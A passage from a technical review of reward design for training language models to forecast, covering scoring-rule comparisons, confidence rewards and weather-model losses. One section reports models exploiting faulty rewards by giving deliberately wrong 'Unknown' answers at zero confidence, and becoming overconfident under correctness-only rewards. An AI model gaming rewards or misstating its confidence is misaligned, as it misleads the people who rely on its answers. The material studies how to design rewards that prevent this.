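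But it does carry the reference's errors. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p, let the reference forecast be m and the weights of the two parts λ and 1 − λ. The best report is then

λp + (1 − λ)m

If the true probability is 10%, the reference is 20% and the weights are equal, the model learns to forecast 15%. More training questions won't change this, because 15% is the forecast that maximizes the expected reward. Compared with training on the outcome alone, equal weights halve the noise from the outcome but give the model half of the reference's bias.

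Xu and colleagues describe how using market prices instead of outcomes as rewards similarly reduces variance but adds bias. Using language models as the reference is likely to introduce some familiar biases. If the leading models all overstate the chance of dramatic events, their average will too. Even when each model is calibrated, the average may not be extreme enough, because each model may have evidence that the others lack. Recalibration on real outcomes can later remove such errors if they are consistent, but errors that vary by topic are harder to remove.

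Mantic's agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. An agent that had mostly learned to imitate its reference could achieve the same result. Mantic's agent also had new training questions and faster research tools, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the mixed reward.

Forecasts can also be rewarded for matching past frequencies instead of a single outcome. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner at any point in an American football game. Rewarding it for the game's result made its calibration worse. They instead rewarded it for matching how often teams had won from similar situations in the past. If the true chance of winning is 80%, a single result has a standard deviation of 40 percentage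 points, while the win rate over 400 independent games has a standard deviation of only 2 points. Using many plays from the same game would help less, because they all share one result.

The trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without this training. But its Brier score only matched those of the general-purpose model and a simple table of past win rates. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining edge to live information from the game. A win rate for similar situations can't reflect a quarterback's injury unless the definition of "similar" includes it, and a narrower definition leaves fewer games to average. The method suits sports, where thousands of games resemble one another, much better than one-off political events.

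Singh and colleagues also found that training on the forecast's score corrupted the model's reasoning. GRPO reinforces every word of a successful rollout, so a lucky result strengthens bad arguments along with the forecast. To fix this, they tried either having the model forecast without reasoning first or letting it reason but applying the updates only to the forecast. The second approach kept the reasoning coherent, and the forecasts followed from it.

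The drawback is that a model can't learn to reason better from updates that skip its reasoning. If an agent does its own research, skipping the search steps as well would make its forecasts measurably worse. When Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles found by their trained agent instead of those found by the untrained agent, the models' Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016.

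## Five scoring rules compared as rewards for one language model

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of strictly proper reward matters when training a language model. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that Mantic also used, and changed only the reward. The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family.

### The experiment

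The questions came from news published between July 2024 and January 2026 and covered events 7 to 90 days ahead in fields such as politics, business and sport. One question, dated 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model received the exact conditions for a "yes" and summaries of ten news articles published before the forecast date. A separate system, which never saw the model's forecast, determined the outcome from later articles.

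There were 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Each copy of the model trained for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. That is 6,400 questions, less than one full pass through the training set. Training used GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation and updated only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network.

Each copy then answered every test question five times. The table gives the results over all 4,825 forecasts, with the best score in each column in bold.

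| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.7511** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (base model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

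All five trained copies beat the base model. The Brier-trained copy improved the Brier score by 0.0213 (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314). That interval comes from resampling the test questions, so it is good evidence that this copy is better than the base model, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Four of the five copies finished within 0.0032 of each other on the Brier score. The copy trained with Beta(8,8) is the exception, and its ECE is hardly better than the base model's.

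### Rewards that concentrate on part of the scale

The beta family, which comes from Buja and colleagues, has two parameters, α and β, that set where on the probability scale the weight function is large:

w(c) = c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total weight equal to 1. With α = β = 1, the weight is the same everywhere, which gives the Brier score up to a constant factor. Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, so it emphasises fairly unlikely events. Beta(8,8) peaks at 50% and falls steeply on both sides.

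The steepness is easier to see from the miscalibration penalties. The next table gives the penalty for an error of eight percentage points at three places on the scale, as a multiple of the penalty in the middle.

| Reward | True 2%, forecast 10% | True 46%, forecast 54% | True 98%, forecast 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 1 | 0.000007 |
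| Beta(8,8) | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0002 |

Beta(8,8) penalizes a forecast of 10% for a 2% risk about one four-thousandth as much as an error of the same size in the middle of the scale. Suppose two rollouts forecast 2% and 10% and the event doesn't happen. The better forecast earns 0.085 more under the log score and 0.0096 more under the Brier score, but only 0.000003 more under Beta(8,8), which is too small a difference for the model to learn much from. Fewer than three in ten of the questions resolved to "yes", so many of them probably called for low forecasts, where a Beta(8,8) reward barely corrects the base model's errors. That would explain an ECE of 0.095.

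Trading accuracy at the ends of the scale for accuracy in the middle can't be the whole explanation, because the Beta(8,8) copy should then have done well on the Beta(8,8) score. It came last of the five trained copies on that score, with −0.1113 against −0.1078 for the Brier-trained copy. The spherical and Beta(2,8) copies each came third under their own rules. The models in the two-group example had to win under their own rules because they were the best available under those rules, but these three copies evidently were not. The Beta(8,8) copy may have learned less overall because so many of its training questions produced almost no signal.

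### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's decomposition gives the same result for a bold forecaster and a timid one. Turtel and colleagues used another decomposition, from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which divides a forecaster's errors by source. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. *Information* is the part of the variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and *noise* is the remaining variation.

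They explain the terms with the example of a fair coin tossed twice. Forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25% before the first toss.

| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Knows nothing and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1996 |
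| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.1250 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
| Sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and takes them for the pair | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |

In this table, information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and noise is the variance of the forecasts minus that covariance. With those definitions,

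Brier score = uncertainty − information + noise + bias²

where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The last two forecasters have the same Brier score, but one of them knows nothing useful. The other has a real clue and buries it under an irrelevant one.

For real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues use a more complicated method. They suppose that an event happens when the sum of all the relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster's reading of that sum may be shifted (bias), cover only some of the signals (information) and include irrelevant ones (noise). They assume that all these hidden quantities are normally distributed, and that forecasters turn their readings into probabilities without knowing how biased or noisy they are. The second assumption is necessary because a forecaster who corrected perfectly for her own noise would look just like one with less information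 and no noise.

To compare two forecasters, the method replaces the first one's bias, information and noise with the second one's, one at a time, and records how much the expected Brier score changes. Each change depends on the order of replacement, so the method averages it over all six orders.

### The error profile under each reward

Turtel and colleagues compared each trained copy with the base model in this way. The figures below are percentages of the base model's Brier score, and a negative figure means the component got worse. The last column is the sum of the other three.

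| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

The log and Brier copies improved by almost the same amount, and lower bias was the largest source of improvement for both. The second largest was lower noise for the log copy and more information for the Brier copy. The Brier copy led the other copies in information, but Beta(8,8) was only 0.02 points behind.

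Bias reduction is the largest gain for every reward, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8). The trained copies gave low probabilities much more often than the base model did, which suggests that the base model mostly expected too many events to happen. People seem to improve differently. When Satopää and colleagues applied the method to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, they found that training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters helped mainly by reducing noise.

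Much of the gain from lower bias might have been available without reinforcement learning. Shifting the forecasts in each bin by that bin's average error lowers the Brier score by the mean square of those bin errors, which is at least the square of the ECE. This minimum reduction is 0.012 for the base model, more than half of what training on the Brier score achieved. It is 0.009 for the Beta(8,8) copy, enough to bring its Brier score down to 0.164 or lower, level with the best uncorrected copies. These estimates are slightly generous because the correction is fitted and tested on the same questions. But they show why a recalibrated base model would be a useful control. Xu and colleagues call for such a comparison between training on a proper score and using a separate calibrator, with the same data, model and computing budget for both.

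### Six more training runs

With only one training run per reward, a small difference between two copies of the model may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards, using three random seeds for each.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, mean | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Log, range | 0.1638 to 0.1670 | −0.5184 to −0.5096 | 0.0312 to 0.0632 | 0.7354 to 0.7431 |
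| Brier, mean | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |
| Brier, range | 0.1635 to 0.1682 | −0.5268 to −0.5195 | 0.0589 to 0.0732 | 0.7331 to 0.7521 |

On average, the copies trained on the Brier score now did slightly worse on the Brier score than those trained on the log score. The difference of 0.0011 is much smaller than the spread between runs with the same reward, so it is weak evidence about which reward is better. The Brier copy's lead in AUC also disappeared. Two of the three new Brier runs had a lower AUC than any of the log runs.

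The log copies' advantage on the log score was more consistent. All three beat all three Brier copies, which would happen one time in 20 if the reward made no difference. They were also better calibrated on average, although the worst log copy had a higher ECE than the best Brier copy.

Mantic's experience, published by Thinking Machines, was that training is steadier with the Brier score. In these runs, the final Brier scores were, if anything, a little more spread out after training on the Brier score. Three runs are too few to settle the question, and a run can be unstable during training and still finish with a good score.

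The difference in profile persisted across the repeated runs. Relative to the log copies, the Brier copies gained 2.46% from more information but lost 2.28% to noise and 1.19% to bias. Turtel and colleagues put the probability of each of these differences at more than 99.9%. That confidence depends on the statistical model being right, and three runs give little basis for predicting the result of a fourth.

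The difference is also hard to interpret, because "information" in this decomposition isn't only knowledge. Suppose the last forecaster in the coin table, who says 0% or 100%, becomes more cautious and moves both forecasts halfway towards 25%, so that she now says 12.5% or 62.5%. Her information falls by half, from 0.0625 to 0.031, and her noise falls from 0.125 to 0.016, yet she knows as much as before and ranks every case in the same order. The full method behaves similarly. The Brier copies could therefore show more information and more noise than the log copies simply because their forecasts were bolder. That would fit their equal average AUC, and the log score's heavy penalties near 0 and 1 could plausibly have made the log copies more cautious. But equal AUC also fits the reading that Turtel and colleagues prefer, in which the Brier copies extract more from the articles but then obscure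 it by adding noise.

One piece of evidence on noise doesn't depend on the model. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, so a less noisy forecaster should gain less from combining several answers. Turtel and colleagues took the median of each copy's five answers, which is close to an average. In the main runs, this improved the Brier score by 0.0026 for the log copy, the smallest gain of all, and by 0.0038 for the Brier copy, the largest gain among the trained copies. The base model gained 0.0073. This supports the claim that the log copy's answers vary less, but it doesn't show whether caution is the reason.

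### One answer, or five

The ranking of the rewards also depends on how many answers are used per question. When Turtel and colleagues used one answer, the Beta(2,8) copy had the best Brier score (0.1653), the best log score and the lowest ECE. The Brier copy came third on the Brier score, at 0.1655, and the log copy fourth, at 0.1665. When they used the median of five answers, the Brier copy was best on every measure except ECE, including the log score.

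Differences like these are not a sound basis for choosing a reward, because a ranking that changes when the same models answer the same questions again mostly reflects chance.

The profiles are only partly steadier. Under all three ways of evaluating the answers, the Brier copy has the largest gain from information and the log copy has the largest gain from lower noise. For the spherical and Beta(2,8) copies, the noise figure is positive with one answer and negative with the median of five. The Beta(8,8) copy's gain from lower bias shrinks from 4.50% to 1.89%, so its largest gain is now from information.

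### Other differences between the runs

Turtel and colleagues varied only the reward, but the trained copies also wrote answers of very different lengths. The Beta(8,8) copy wrote more than seven times as much per answer as the spherical one. The two copies with the longest answers, Beta(8,8) and Brier, also had the largest gains in information, and a model that reasons for longer may well get more out of ten news summaries. If the reward reliably causes longer answers, any resulting gain in information is a real effect of the reward, but it doesn't follow from the reward's weight function. Part of the profile is due to chance if answer length varies randomly between training runs. Training runs with a fixed answer length would help to separate these two possibilities.

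All five runs also shared one learning rate, although the rewards differ in scale. Suppose two rollouts forecast 20% and 30% for an event that doesn't happen. Their rewards differ by 0.134 under the log score, 0.050 under the Brier score and 0.012 under Beta(8,8). Without standard-deviation normalisation, these differences carry over into the size of the updates unless the optimiser rescales them. A shared learning rate may therefore have suited the log score and left Beta(8,8) training too slowly. Turtel and colleagues say they compare the rewards under a common set-up rather than each at its best. After 200 steps, the copies may also have been at different distances from the forecast that is optimal under all five rewards, in which case longer training would shrink the differences between them.

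The penalty for an answer without a valid probability also varied between rules. Under the log score it was −8, not far below the worst valid score of −6.9. Under Beta(8,8) it was −1, while the worst valid score is about −0.5 and the average was −0.11. One such answer could therefore outweigh the differences among the valid forecasts in its group. At most 0.27% of answers in testing were invalid, and Turtel and colleagues don't expect them to have mattered much.

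Clipping the forecasts probably mattered little for questions like these. It limits what the study can show about very rare events, but even without clipping, 965 test questions would be too few to tell whether a model's one-in-a-thousand forecasts were right.

Three of the five people who wrote the study work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions works, but it would not obviously benefit from any particular reward winning. The improvement over the base model therefore deserves more outside checking than the comparison among rewards. The other two, Satopää and Tetlock, helped devise the bias-information-noise decomposition. That is no reason to distrust the figures, but applying Murphy's decomposition to the same forecasts would have been a useful check.

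### Related experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the five-way comparison. Ye and colleagues used both the Brier score and the log score as rewards, but they designed those runs to test standard-deviation normalisation, not to compare the two scores.

The closest support comes from another task. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions and state their confidence. Rewards that penalized overconfidence less than underconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models, and the reverse also held, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers. This makes it more credible that the shape of a proper reward affects a model's errors. It doesn't confirm the particular profiles that Turtel and colleagues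 report, because the rewards were different and also included credit for correct answers.

A replication could start from Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training a 27-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions with the Brier score as the reward. The recipe splits the questions by date. Running it with several rewards, and several seeds for each, would test whether the profiles hold for a different model and for questions that Lightning Rod Labs didn't produce.

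## Rewards for a correct answer with a stated confidence

Turtel and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so their models only had to give a probability. Other questions have no fixed list of outcomes. When asked who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, for example, a model has to name a person and say how likely that name is to be right. Because the model chooses the answer, it also chooses which event it gives a probability for, and a badly designed reward can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong.

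### Rewarding correctness alone

The usual reward in reasoning training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the stated confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model is always better off guessing.

Tan and colleagues observed both effects in experiments with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two articles. They randomly removed none, one or both of the relevant articles. When both were missing, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters declined to answer 27% of the time before training and 6% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 11% to 21%, so some of the extra guesses were right, but its average confidence also rose, from 57% to 70%.

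An improvement in ECE can hide this problem. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, training with the correctness-only reward raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 25% to 67% and lowered its ECE from 0.70 to 0.32. Its average confidence also rose, from 95% to 99%, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The rise in confidence may be a side effect of reinforcing whole responses, since correct answers tended to come with slightly higher confidence.

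### Subtracting the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple remedy. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

An answer given with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The reward therefore favours honest confidence, and because p² grows with p, it also favours the answer most likely to be right.

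They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, also with some of the relevant articles removed. The last two columns show average results across six other question sets, including trivia, science and school mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | AUC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
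| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUC is at chance level, as would happen if it output 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On mathematics, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

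Damani and colleagues trained the classifier, a second language model, to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well as the combined reward, so a developer who only needs calibrated confidence on familiar questions may not have to change the reward. The combined reward had a clearer advantage on the other tasks, especially in AUC, but its ECE there was still 0.21, which is far from good calibration.

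### When a wrong answer pays

Other ways of combining correctness and confidence into a reward can backfire. The next table gives the expected reward at three probabilities of being right, for a model that tries its best and states its confidence honestly.

| Reward | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
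| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Log score alone | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.33 |

Under all six rewards, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0. Wherever the table has a negative number, the model would get a higher reward by giving such an answer. With correctness plus the log score, this is true for every question where the chance of being right is below about 65%. With a double Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%.

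On yes-or-no questions, a model can't improve its Brier or log score by choosing a bad answer and stating low confidence in it. A low probability for "yes" is a high probability for "no", and the model can't make the event impossible by answering badly.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A reward can't be exploited in this way if it meets two conditions:

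- It is proper.
- At a confidence near zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The second condition is enough because the expected reward for honest effort changes with the chance of being right, p, at the rate f(p) − g(p). Under a proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so f(p) − g(p) is smallest at p = 0. If f(0) ≥ g(0), a higher chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

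Correctness minus the Brier penalty only just satisfies the second condition, because correct and wrong answers both earn exactly 0 at zero confidence. If the penalty is doubled, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. With the log score, the correct answer earns minus infinity, so no finite bonus for correctness is large enough. Developers can still use the log score if they limit how low the confidence can go. Tan and colleagues satisfied the condition by multiplying the log score by about 0.19 and setting the lowest possible confidence at about 0.5%.

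They then trained Qwen 2.5 with each reward. These are its accuracies on the modified HotpotQA questions.

| Reward | Both articles present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
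| Brier penalty or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two faulty combinations reduced the number of correct answers by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. The double Brier penalty reduced it by about a sixth when both articles were present and by more than half when both were missing.

When models were trained on the Brier or log score alone, accuracy was 1% or less for every model and dataset tested. The models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the model trained on the Brier score alone had a near-perfect ECE of 0.005 and Brier score of 0.0002, but it answered only about one question in 10,000 correctly.

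Exploitable rewards did not always reduce accuracy. On the original HotpotQA questions, where the correctness-only model was right 66% of the time, neither faulty combination lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On DeepMath, a harder mathematics set where that model was right 42% of the time, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. This fits the limits of 50% and 65%, but those limits only mark when a wrong answer earns more reward than a genuine attempt, and a model may not learn to exploit this during training. With a third model, Gemma 4, the double Brier penalty did far more harm than the log score, although it is less exploitable in theory.

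### Punishing overconfidence and underconfidence unequally

A proper reward can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Overconfidence here means stating a confidence higher than the chance of being right, even when that confidence is low.

Tan and colleagues built a family of such rewards that all satisfy their two conditions. Their "Overconfidence-k" rewards use a weight function proportional to 1/(1 + kq), which penalizes errors less when q is higher. A model therefore loses less reward for overstating its confidence than for understating it by the same amount. The "Underconfidence-k" rewards use 1/(1 + k(1 − q)) and have the opposite effect. As k grows, the Overconfidence-k rewards approach the correctness-only reward, and the Underconfidence-k rewards approach what they call the Brier-log hybrid.

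For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the miscalibration penalties are:

| Reward | Stated confidence 30% | Stated confidence 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.038 | 0.055 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy minus average confidence to see whether the models' errors followed from the training reward. This difference is negative for a model that is overconfident on average. The next table gives this signed error first and the expected calibration error (ECE) second.

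| Model and questions | Correctness only | Over-1000 | Over-4 | Correctness minus Brier | Under-4 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | −0.32 / 0.32 | −0.18 / 0.18 | −0.04 / 0.06 | −0.02 / 0.02 | +0.04 / 0.04 | −0.01 / 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | −0.57 / 0.57 | −0.08 / 0.08 | −0.01 / 0.02 | +0.01 / 0.05 | +0.04 / 0.04 | +0.03 / 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | −0.33 / 0.33 | −0.33 / 0.33 | −0.13 / 0.13 | −0.12 / 0.12 | −0.11 / 0.11 | −0.11 / 0.11 |
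| Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | −0.55 / 0.55 | −0.23 / 0.23 | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.06 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.06 | −0.05 / 0.05 |
| Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | −0.38 / 0.38 | −0.33 / 0.33 | −0.21 / 0.21 | −0.15 / 0.15 | −0.16 / 0.16 | −0.18 / 0.18 |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath | −0.45 / 0.45 | −0.10 / 0.10 | −0.19 / 0.19 | −0.06 / 0.07 | −0.07 / 0.07 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA | −0.59 / 0.59 | −0.39 / 0.39 | −0.09 / 0.09 | +0.06 / 0.07 | −0.02 / 0.09 | −0.02 / 0.06 |

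The results in the left half of the table match the theory well. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident model in every row, and Overconfidence-1000 usually produced the second most overconfident. The main exception is Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers may have distorted the results.

The pattern is much weaker on the right. For Qwen 3 on the modified HotpotQA questions, the rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily produced slightly more overconfident models than the Brier penalty. Underconfidence-4 produced an underconfident model in only two of seven rows, and the hybrid in one. Tan and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, so many of these small differences could be due to chance.

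The strong result on the left may also come from weak penalties rather than asymmetry. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes errors in either direction, as the table of penalties shows. All three models were very overconfident before training, and a weak penalty may have corrected them less. A fairer test would use rewards with equally large penalties overall, or start from an underconfident model.

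The averages don't show errors that depend on difficulty. When trained with a reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty, Qwen 2.5 had an ECE of only 0.02 on BigMath, but its confidence was 9 points too low on the easiest third of the questions and 19 points too high on the hardest third. Recalibration based on the stated confidence alone can't fully correct this, because a confidence of 70% may be too low for an easy question and too high for a hard one.

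Safe rewards can also weaken the incentive to attempt hard problems. When a model has a 10% chance of being right and states that confidence, its expected reward is 0.01 with the Brier penalty and 0.005 with the hybrid. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 42% accuracy when trained with a reward for correctness alone, 41% with the Brier penalty and 26% with the hybrid. The hybrid's tiny reward for attempting hard problems could plausibly explain this drop, although its accuracy fell much less on the other question sets.

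### Naming the outcome of a future event

The same weakness appeared in a forecasting experiment. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Most of the answers were people or places. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to name an outcome and give its probability, using news published at least a month before the question's resolution date.

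They compared three rewards on 207 questions from July 2025. Correctness alone gave poor calibration, with a worse average score than a model that always states zero confidence. The reward from Damani and colleagues improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then counted correctness twice:

2y − (q − y)²

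This reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. Accuracy rose further, and the calibration-sensitive score was about as good as before.

Suppose the model guesses a name with 5% confidence and happens to be right. The guess scores about 0.10 under the original reward, so training hardly reinforces it, and about 1.10 under the new one. A wrong guess at the same confidence scores −0.0025 under both. The best strategy is also the same under both rewards, but the new one makes it much easier for training to find a good answer to a hard question. This matters in forecasting, where models of this size name the right outcome only about a fifth of the time.

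The confidence term gives a wrong answer a higher score when its stated confidence is lower. One question in the training run was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The untrained model predicted South Korea with 85% confidence. The correct answer was India. After 400 training steps, the model's answer was still wrong, but its score had risen from −0.72 to −0.36, which corresponds to a confidence of 60%.

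This comparison is the closest evidence on how such rewards affect real forecasts. It covers one model and few questions, so the large drop in "Unknown" answers is more convincing than any small difference in scores.

### Known answers and open outcomes

Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a fixed set of correct answers. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has answered such a question, the answer is either right or wrong, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the model's limited information or computing power. A better model can therefore become both more accurate and more confident. But for an election that is still open, 60% may be the right probability for the leading candidate however good the forecaster is. Confidence that grows with the length and polish of an argument could be reliable in mathematics but misleading for elections.

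Forecasting questions can also give a noisier training signal. If a model solves a mathematics problem 60% of the time, about five of its eight rollouts will be right, so a single group already gives a rough estimate of its success rate. If all eight rollouts on a forecasting question name the same candidate, they are all right or all wrong. The noise from single outcomes is then much harder to average out, and the calibration that these rewards achieved on HotpotQA doesn't show how many forecasting questions a model would need.

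A single answer with a stated confidence also leaves out the probabilities of the other answers. "Candidate A, 40%" could mean that candidate B has a 35% chance, or that a dozen others have 5% each, and a company preparing for the likely winners would need to know which. Chandak and colleagues score the model as if it gave every other answer a probability of zero, and acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct.

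Skill at one question format doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In a separate test, Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions of one type at a time. Training on yes-or-no questions barely improved its answers to open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts. A mixture of the two gave the best compromise. Training on forecasting did improve the model's calibration on three standard tests of facts and reasoning, where the answers are already known. None of the three studies tested whether training on questions with known answers improves calibration about the future.

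## Weather models and other forecasts of quantities

Weather models forecast many quantities at once. One version of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, outputs about 86 million values for every six-hour step, including wind, temperature and humidity at points on a global grid. Developers trained GraphCast and similar models to minimize squared or absolute error, averaged over all the values they output. By 2023, several of these models matched or beat the leading physics-based model in forecasts up to ten days ahead, but their maps were too smooth and their storms too weak.

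### Why the storms fade

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of five neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, and nothing in the data shows which. The expected errors, added up over the five cells, are:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in one cell | 640 | 32 |
| No storm | 400 | **20** |
| 4 m/s in all five cells | **320** | 32 |

When a model forecasts a storm in the wrong grid cell, the forecast is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for adding one that doesn't exist. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. It makes a realistic but misplaced storm score worse than no storm. As in the earlier rain example, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, here a slight breeze everywhere, which cannot happen, while the one with the lowest expected absolute error is the median, here no storm.

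The smearing gets worse with lead time, because a storm a week away could end up in many more than five cells.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much variation a model should lose. If the real quantity has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is

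σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The expected squared error is lowest when σ, the forecast's standard deviation relative to the weather's, equals ρ, the correlation between the two. When the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast varies only half as much as the weather. The same result holds at each spatial scale. Large pressure systems are predictable days ahead and keep most of their strength in the forecast, while small features fade. Subich and colleagues tracked features with a wavelength of about 400 km while GraphCast was training. The strength of these features in the forecasts fell sharply and then partly recovered, closely following their correlation with the truth.

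The remedy was a small change to the loss. If a is the strength of the forecast's features at one scale, b the strength of the real ones and c the correlation between them, the squared error at that scale is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

A model can shrink the second term by making *a* smaller. Subich and colleagues replaced *ab* with the larger of *a*² and *b*², so that weakening the features below their real strength no longer reduces the term. They then fine-tuned GraphCast on the new loss for about 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a model of this size from scratch. Fine-tuning improved GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts vary as much as real weather, from 1,250 km to 160 km. It also improved forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds.

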